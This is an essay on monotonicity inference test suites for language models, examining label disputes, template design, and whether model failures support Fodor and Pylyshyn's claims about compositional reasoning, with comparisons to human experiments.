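| Many British delegates spoke. Many delegates spoke. | entailment | Thirty of 40 British delegates spoke, but nobody else in a group of 1,000 did. |
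| All dogs danced. Most dogs danced. | entailment | The listener takes "most" to mean "most but not all". |
| All mammals who waltzed danced. Some mammals who waltzed danced. | entailment | No mammal waltzed. |

The first two rows depend on whether a word is taken to express a number or a proportion, and the suites differ on this. A theorem prover can't settle the question, because it uses whatever formula the designers assign to the word.

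The inference from "All dogs danced" to "Most dogs danced" is valid if there are any dogs, and Richardson and colleagues include it in the ordering that generates their labels. But a speaker who knows that all the dogs danced would normally say so, so a listener may reject "Most dogs danced" as misleading. A model that learned from such usage to reject the inference would score lower.

Empty sets cause a more serious problem, because the rules can be chained. In the fragments, a noun with a relative clause counts as narrower than the noun alone, and "all" may become "some". Consider these steps:

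1. "All mammals danced."
2. "All mammals who waltzed danced." ("Mammals" is in a downward position and becomes narrower.)
3. "Some mammals who waltzed danced." ("All" becomes the weaker "some".)

The conclusion is that some mammals waltzed, but perhaps they all danced the tango instead. The last step is valid only if we assume that "mammals who waltzed" describes something. Geiger and colleagues made such assumptions explicit by giving them to the prover as extra premises. The model being tested doesn't see those premises, so it may be reasoning correctly from what it was given when it answers "neutral" to the third step.

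Conditionals raise the same kind of doubt. MED labels the inference from "If it is fine tomorrow, we'll go on a picnic" to "If it is fine tomorrow in the field, we'll go on a picnic" as valid. By the same rule, the premise would also entail "If it is fine tomorrow and the car breaks down, we'll go on a picnic", which few speakers would accept.

### Why keep the vocabulary small

A small vocabulary makes it easier to find the cause of an error. If a model mislabels the pair "No mammals swam" and "No dugongs swam", the cause may be its handling of "no" or a lack of information that dugongs are mammals. Geiger and colleagues made word knowledge trivial to rule out the second explanation. The opposite approach has a drawback, as in HELP, where Yanaka and colleagues judged over a quarter of the sampled pairs unnatural.

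Crowdworkers write better English than generators do, but they can depart from the pattern that justifies the label. One worker had to make "atmosphere" more specific in "The moon has no atmosphere" and wrote "The moon has no atmosphere, and the gravity force is too low". The new sentence adds a claim about gravity, so the premise doesn't entail it. The pair still passed a check that required three workers to agree with the computed label. A generator can't make this mistake, since it uses only the replacements its designers allow.

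Richardson and colleagues also argue that a good test often needs items that are hard even for people, as long as the items rest on sound formal principles. Three levels of nesting, for example, are reasonable to test even if most readers give up at two. Requiring crowd workers to agree unanimously tends to remove such hard items, and MED's filter probably did so.

The strongest reason to use small grammars is that they give researchers control over the training data. They can't withhold a combination of quantifier and replacement unless they know every place where it occurs. A corpus gives them less control. Rozanova and colleagues split HELP so that no sentence context appeared in both the training and test data, but similar contexts with the same operator could still appear in both.

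For a model pretrained on English, narrow templates seem to be a bigger problem than a small vocabulary. BERT still performed adequately when Richardson and colleagues replaced all the nouns and verbs, but did much worse when the systematicity sentences simply began with an adverb. Vocabulary matters more for Goodwin and colleagues' networks, which had no pretraining and had trouble with new words.

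### Varying one factor at a time

A better suite could keep a small core grammar and change one thing about a base pair while keeping the rest fixed. Take "No dogs ran" and "No small dogs ran":

| Factor | Changed pair | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | No plumbers sang. No tall plumbers sang. | dependence on particular nouns and verbs |
| Opening | Near the shore, no dogs ran. Near the shore, no small dogs ran. | dependence on the quantifier's place |
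| Argument | Every dog ran. Every dog ran quickly. | whether the model finds the right argument |
| Length | No dogs ran or walked. No dogs ran. | confusion of "longer" with "narrower" |
| Operator | If dogs ran, Tom left. If small dogs ran, Tom left. | transfer beyond determiners |
| Place of the change | Some dogs which chased no cats ran. Some small dogs which chased no cats ran. | counting operators without regard to structure |

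The "argument" row also changes "no" to "every", so it needs an intermediate pair, "Every dog ran" and "Every small dog ran", to separate the two effects. Each variant has a matching base pair, so their scores can be compared directly. Changing one factor at a time won't reveal every failure. BERT handled each quantifier alone but failed when the quantifiers were nested, so the next step is to test combinations of two factors.

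For a fixed number of pairs, using more templates with fewer fillings each gives a more precise score. Suppose a suite has 1,200 pairs and the correlation between results on pairs from the same template, ρ, is 0.2. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is ±18 points with six templates of 200 fillings each and ±6 points with 60 templates of 20 fillings each.

Adding templates also raises the chance that one is faulty, and a fault affects every pair built from that template. To find faults in their mathematics templates, Enevoldsen and colleagues generated 20 versions of each problem and reviewed by hand every template that a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, got wrong. In one, the question was how much more likely one outcome was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference. The same check would find a monotonicity template that uses "few". The designers could then state the intended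 reading in the prompt, or score that template separately and ask people to judge the same pairs.

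## From test failures to claims about compositional reasoning

A score records how one model answered one set of sentences. Getting from there to a conclusion about whether neural networks reason compositionally takes several more steps, and papers on the suites rarely set them all out. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Understanding a language requires systematic inference, so anyone who can draw one inference can draw others of the same form.
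2. Monotonicity tests measure this ability.
3. Neural models fail the tests.
4. The failure comes from the kind of model and not from its training data.
5. Therefore, neural models do not reason compositionally.

### Where the argument comes from

The link between understanding and systematicity became disputed in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units. The paper defended the "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on symbols with parts, much like logical formulas.

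Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example contrasts learning English with memorising a phrase book. A tourist with a phrase book may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But a native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John". They explain this by arguing that the two sentences, and the two thoughts, have the same parts, and that each part means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. The networks they had in mind have no such parts, so nothing in their design would ensure that a network with one ability also had the other.

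One of their examples of systematic inference is an upward monotonicity inference. They suggest that nobody infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a version with four names, but fails to infer it from a version with three.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, defended neural networks by arguing that connectionists do not reject structured representations and had often tried to build them into networks. Other researchers offered particular networks as answers to the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, argues that connectionists face a dilemma. If a network can't explain why thought is systematic, it is not an adequate theory of the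 mind. If it explains this by implementing a "language of thought", a system of mental symbols with its own grammar, it is not an alternative to the classical view.

That debate was about explaining minds, and a test score can't settle it. *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture* (van Gelder and Niklasson, 1994) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn require systematicity to follow from the basic design alone. A network trained to be systematic would therefore not satisfy them. A network that fails the test adds little to their case, because they already held that networks can lack systematicity. Monotonicity tests address the narrower question of whether a given network has the ability after a given course of training.

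### How far the published claims go

The wording of the conclusions varies widely. After BERT scored 2.2% on MoNLI's negated pairs, Geiger and colleagues wrote that the result "is not conclusive evidence" that the models "are unable to learn" how "not" works, and then retrained them.

Yanaka and colleagues call the conclusions from earlier tests with artificial languages controversial, because the failures might not come from an inability to handle compositionality. But in the abstract of the same paper, they report results for only "three neural models" (an LSTM, a TreeLSTM and BERT) and then conclude that "the generalization ability of neural models is limited" to sentences built much like the training sentences.

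Geiger and colleagues went further in their 2019 paper on fair splits, heading one section "The Problem is Architecture" and describing their results as "calling into question the viability of the standard models for semantics". None of the four standard models they tested was a transformer. Basmov and colleagues tested large language models in 2023 and expected their negative conclusion to hold for models they had not tested.

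### What passing and failing measure

Fodor and Pylyshyn apply systematicity to the grammar of a language, not its vocabulary. They accept that people learn words more or less independently, so someone may know "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. Monotonicity tests mix the two kinds of knowledge. A model that treats "no" correctly but has never learned that "few" is downward monotone has a gap in its vocabulary. If it handles "few" in a short sentence but not inside a relative clause, that is a failure of systematicity, because "few" should mean the same in both places.

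By this standard, BERT's low scores on MED and MoNLI may show only that it had not learned how "no" and "not" affect an inference. Its failure to generalize from quantifiers in simple sentences to quantifiers in nested ones is much better evidence for the argument.

A model can also pass by using a shortcut. Decomp-Attn ignores word order, yet it reached 93.5% on the monotonicity fragments after training, even though polarity depends on sentence structure. Shortcuts weaken any claim that a model reasons well, but they barely weaken an argument based on failure, because a model that fails has learned neither the rule nor the shortcut.

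Disputed labels are a bigger problem for that argument. Sippel and Szymanik (2018), in *Monotonicity and the Complexity of Reasoning with Quantifiers*, cite a study in which adults rejected true but underinformative statements 84% of the time. "Some dogs danced" is such a statement when all the dogs danced. The semantic fragments label the step from "all" to "some" as an entailment, so a model that interprets "some" as people often do could lose marks there even if its logic is sound. This objection doesn't apply to the systematicity splits, because their training data followed the same conventions as the test.

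The premise that neural models fail is also partly out of date, since the chance-level scores on MED come from models from 2019 to 2023. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on QMFOL, whose problems chain together many "every" statements. QMFOL doesn't isolate monotonicity, so newer models still need to be tested on MED, but this score makes a general failure unlikely.

### Is the model or the data to blame?

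Much of the evidence suggests that the failures come from the training data. MultiNLI has almost no downward inferences, and brief retraining raised BERT's scores on the fragments and on MoNLI to 90% or more. Yanaka and colleagues warn that testing models trained on such corpora "might severely underestimate the ability of the models", which is why they generated their own training pairs. Some of the earlier tests on artificial languages were also unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because the training data did not determine the answers.

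The fair splits were meant to rule this out, and they produced the clearest evidence that the architecture was at fault. On identical data, two networks that merged premise and hypothesis along the correct tree scored 80% and 90%, while the four standard networks scored at most 54%.

However, Geiger and colleagues also trained all six networks using only the label for each whole pair, without labels for the phrases inside it. All six then failed on the hardest split, including the two with the right tree built in. Geiger and colleagues expected this because the task is unfair without the phrase labels, but it still means that the right architecture was not enough by itself. When the training data contained a lot of redundant information, the two tree-based networks reached 100% with or without the phrase labels, while the standard networks could not get a perfect score without them. A better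 architecture therefore reduced how much information the training data had to make explicit.

Those who blame the model can reasonably reply to the retraining results that repairing one pattern is not generalisation. BERT learned to combine familiar quantifiers with familiar replacements, but its accuracy fell sharply when the same sentences began with an adverb. It was also close to guessing on sentences nested two levels deeper than its training data. Yanaka and colleagues note that they could add sentences with opening adverbs to the training data, but this "would require feeding all combinations of inference pairs into the models". A learner that understood what "several" means would not need to see every combination.

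This reply is convincing about what BERT had learned, but it does not establish why BERT learned no more. The failure at greater depth could come from a limit of transformers, from the length of the sentences, or from training that rewarded any rule that worked at the depths it covered. To show that the architecture is responsible, an experiment has to find another learner that succeeds on the same data. None of the three networks in the 2020 experiments generalised two levels deeper. For nested quantifiers, the successful learner is a hypothetical procedure that stores a direction for each quantifier and multiplies signs.

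The results do support one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's predictions, that learning in networks is sensitive to frequency, so what a network infers from "A and B" depends on how often the two went together in training. After extra training on HELP, BERT did better on whichever direction was more common in the added data. This counts against the network only if people's inferences don't depend on frequency in the same way.

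### How people do on the same kind of inference

The closest human equivalent of the nested tests is an experiment that Geurts and van der Slik published in 2005. Participants judged whether arguments of this form were valid:

- At most two teachers played against fewer than three parents.
- All the parents were cyclists.
- Therefore, at most two teachers played against fewer than three cyclists.

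This argument is valid, because the reversals from "at most" and "fewer than" cancel and "parents" can become the broader "cyclists". Sippel and Szymanik give the success rates for twelve valid combinations of quantifiers:

| First quantifier | Second quantifier "more than" (upward) | Second quantifier "fewer than" (downward) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at least | 96% | 53% |
| every | 91% | 71% |
| most | 91% | 62% |
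| some | 87% | 60% |
| no | 53% | 73% |
| at most | 38% | 36% |

People did well only when both quantifiers were upward. With "at most", most participants rejected valid arguments, performing worse than chance. "No" and "at most" are both downward, but their success rates differ by 37 points when "fewer than" follows. If a network's score changed this much when one downward quantifier replaced another, researchers would take it as a failure of systematicity.

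BERT scored 28.7% on MED's double reversals after training on HELP. That is well below the human rate for "no" with "fewer than", but not far below the human rate for "at most" with "fewer than". The comparison is rough because MED's pairs include invalid inferences and its sentences are more varied.

People also accept too many invalid inferences. In *The effect of negative polarity items on inference verification*, Szabolcsi, Bott and McElree gave 28 students in New York short stories with sentences like "Almost no campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold", then asked whether it would be reasonable to say that almost no campers had caught a cold. It is, and the students got 87% of such items right. Other stories said that almost every camper had had a sunburn or caught a cold, from which it does not follow that almost every camper had caught a cold. The students correctly rejected only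 58% of these inferences. They got about 95% of simple filler questions right, so they had understood the task.

Someone who ignored the quantifier would accept the two kinds of inference equally often, so the two accuracies would add up to 100. The students' accuracies add up to 145. BERT's upward and downward scores on MED added up to 105.5 after training on MultiNLI alone and 146.3 after HELP was added. The students had no training on labelled pairs, whereas BERT had about 36,000 closely related ones, and the two tests differ in other ways. Still, the students were clearly sensitive to direction, though far from the 200 a perfect reasoner would score.

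The experiment also tested whether words like "any" and "ever" help people with these inferences, since such words mostly occur in downward contexts. The students took about 0.6 seconds longer to read sentences in which "any" or "ever" was out of place, so they noticed the mismatch. But adding these words to the downward sentences left accuracy at 87%, and in a follow-up experiment it slowed reading. Knowing where "ever" belongs therefore does not seem to help people make the inferences. The LSTMs that Jumelet and colleagues studied had learned where "ever" belongs, but this result is a reason not to assume that they had also learned the inferences.

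### Why downward contexts are hard for people

Later studies confirm that downward quantifiers take people more effort to process. Bott, Klein and Schlotterbeck, in *Witness Sets, Polarity Reversal and the Processing of Quantified Sentences*, summarise experiments in which people found them harder both to check against a situation and to draw inferences from. The reason is less clear. *The processing cost of Downward Entailingness* links the extra effort to the number of downward operators in a sentence's logical structure. The title of a paper by Schlotterbeck, Ramotowska and colleagues (2020), *Representational complexity and pragmatics cause the monotonicity effect*, names two causes, and the second concerns how people use language rather than logic.

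Part of the difficulty with downward monotonicity may be unrelated to the direction of inference. Bott et al. (2018) distinguish the effect of direction from an "empty-set" effect, which occurs when a sentence is true because nothing fits the description. They found the empty-set effect by comparing "none or three dots" with "one or three dots", although "none or three" is neither upward nor downward. Negative wording may also contribute. Agmon, Loewenstein and Grodzinsky, in *Measuring the cognitive cost of downward monotonicity by controlling for negative polarity*, separate its effect from that of reversal by using adjectives as a comparison. "Small" is the negative partner of "large", as "few" is of "many", but only "few" reverses inferences.

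The same confusion affects BERT's low scores on downward inferences in MED. Pairs with "small" or "large" in place of "few" or "many" would be one way to separate the effects of negative wording and reversal in models too.

### Does human error count against human systematicity?

Van Gelder and Niklasson cite a 1983 study in which psychologists, biologists and physicists judged conditional arguments. Only 41% recognised modus tollens ("If P then Q; not Q; therefore not P") as valid when it was written with letters, but 69% did when it used concrete sentences such as "If Rex is a terrier, then he likes apples". The two versions have the same structure, so a mind that worked only on structure should treat them alike. Van Gelder and Niklasson conclude that, for conditional reasoning at least, the facts about systematicity count against the classical view.

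Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute such errors to limited resources. They had already answered a similar objection about sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most people can't follow. In their view, people know the rules but run short of memory and attention. They note as evidence that performance often improves when people have more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. They add that other recursive sentences, such as "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", are easy.

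If that is right, people should make more errors on inferences that take more work. Sippel and Szymanik tested a version of this idea with a natural logic that gives each rule a weight. They predict the success rate by subtracting a proof's weight from 100. For "at most" followed by "more than", the weight is 53, so the predicted success rate is 47%. The actual rate was 38%. Across the twelve combinations, the predictions account for 88% of the variation.

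This moderately supports the view that people have the rules and apply them imperfectly. Sippel and Szymanik concede that their costs may seem post hoc. They also need a special discount for "no" and "all" to explain why these are easier than "at most". Even with that discount, they predict 55% for "at most" with "fewer than", where people scored 36%.

Human error therefore doesn't show that people lack systematic competence, but the same defence has to be available to neural models. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks could not use it. They argued that a network's memory is part of its wiring, so adding memory changes the machine. A language model that writes out its reasoning avoids this problem, because the text serves as extra memory while the network's connections stay the same. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score on QMFOL from 60.3% to 97.4%, although much of this gain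 came from telling "false" apart from "unknown". By the pencil-and-paper criterion, the lower score reflects limited resources more than missing knowledge. A classicist could answer that a network with its own notes is a symbol system, which returns the debate to McLaughlin's dilemma.

BERT can't take notes, so the criterion doesn't apply to it directly, but its errors on MoNLI look different from people's. It got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right and almost none of the pairs with "not". A missing rule would produce this pattern, whereas a rule that is merely hard to apply should work at least some of the time.

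### Three claims of different size

The conclusion that "neural models do not reason compositionally" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is very different.

| Subject of the claim | Example | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particular trained models | BERT trained on MultiNLI mostly ignores whether a context is upward or downward. | well supported |
| An architecture | Transformers can't learn to apply monotonicity at new depths. | open, and dependent on training |
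| Neural networks in general | Neural networks can't do logical inference. | false |

The suites support claims about particular models well, and those claims are useful to anyone who relies on the model. The claims don't carry over to a version of the same model with different training. For example, BERT trained with HELP and BERT trained without it differ by almost 50 points on downward pairs.

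A claim about an architecture has to cover every way of training it, and training methods keep changing. For example, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented rules, so that it had to work out new word meanings from a few examples every time. It then combined new words about as accurately as people who had the same examples, but it still failed when the answers had to be longer than those it had practised.

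*Recombination without composition* (2026) reports systematic limits in networks that learned this way. Later results on nesting are mixed. GPT-2 lost accuracy beyond its training depths, but transformers that reuse their layers reached longer chains of reasoning, and weights that can handle nesting are known to exist. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary training on shallow examples often fails to produce a rule that works at any depth, but it doesn't show that transformers can't represent or learn such a rule.

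### Computer-checked proofs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

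Proofs like this contain many monotonicity steps. Applying a theorem about all real numbers to the positive ones is a downward step under "every", and inferring "less than 3" from "less than 2" is an upward one. Mathematical statements also nest quantifiers, as in "for every ε there is a δ such that for every x…". A neural network that helps write a valid proof of this length can carry out such inferences, so the claim that neural networks can't do logical inference is false.

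Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, and Lean rejects faulty steps, so the network did not have to be right every time. Neither fact is enough to defend the claim, because Lean can't supply correct steps. The proof does leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's question open. They could say that Claude must have implemented a system of symbols and rules, which a correct proof doesn't rule out. Interchange interventions are better suited to the question, and researchers using them found that BERT had partly learned a structure like the natural logic tree.

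### Reliability on plain sentences

A proof checker makes a model's occasional errors harmless, but most uses of language models have no checker. It is still uncertain how often a model without one draws the right conclusion from an ordinary sentence, regardless of topic. Being able to prove theorems doesn't guarantee a high rate. For example, when asked questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", Claude Sonnet 5 often gave the excluded city, in this case Madrid.

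An average score is not enough to measure this. Van Gelder and Niklasson propose defining systematicity by listing, for each ability a system has, the structurally related abilities it must also have. For a monotonicity suite, such a list could group pairs that have the same quantifiers and kind of replacement but different nouns. A model that gets 90% of the pairs right in every group has probably learned the rules but makes occasional errors. A model that gets every pair right in nine groups and none in the tenth is missing a rule. If a model always gets the pairs about dogs right and the pairs about plumbers wrong, its inferences depend on content, as the scientists' did with modus tollens.

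Asking each question several times would separate random slips from errors tied to particular words. Giving the same items to people would set a realistic standard. When Basmov and colleagues did this with pairs from MED in 2023, people did far better than any model they tested. Repeating the comparison with current models, with reasoning on and off, would show whether the gap has closed. Nested sentences need their own human baseline, since people who do well on one quantifier may reject most valid arguments with two.
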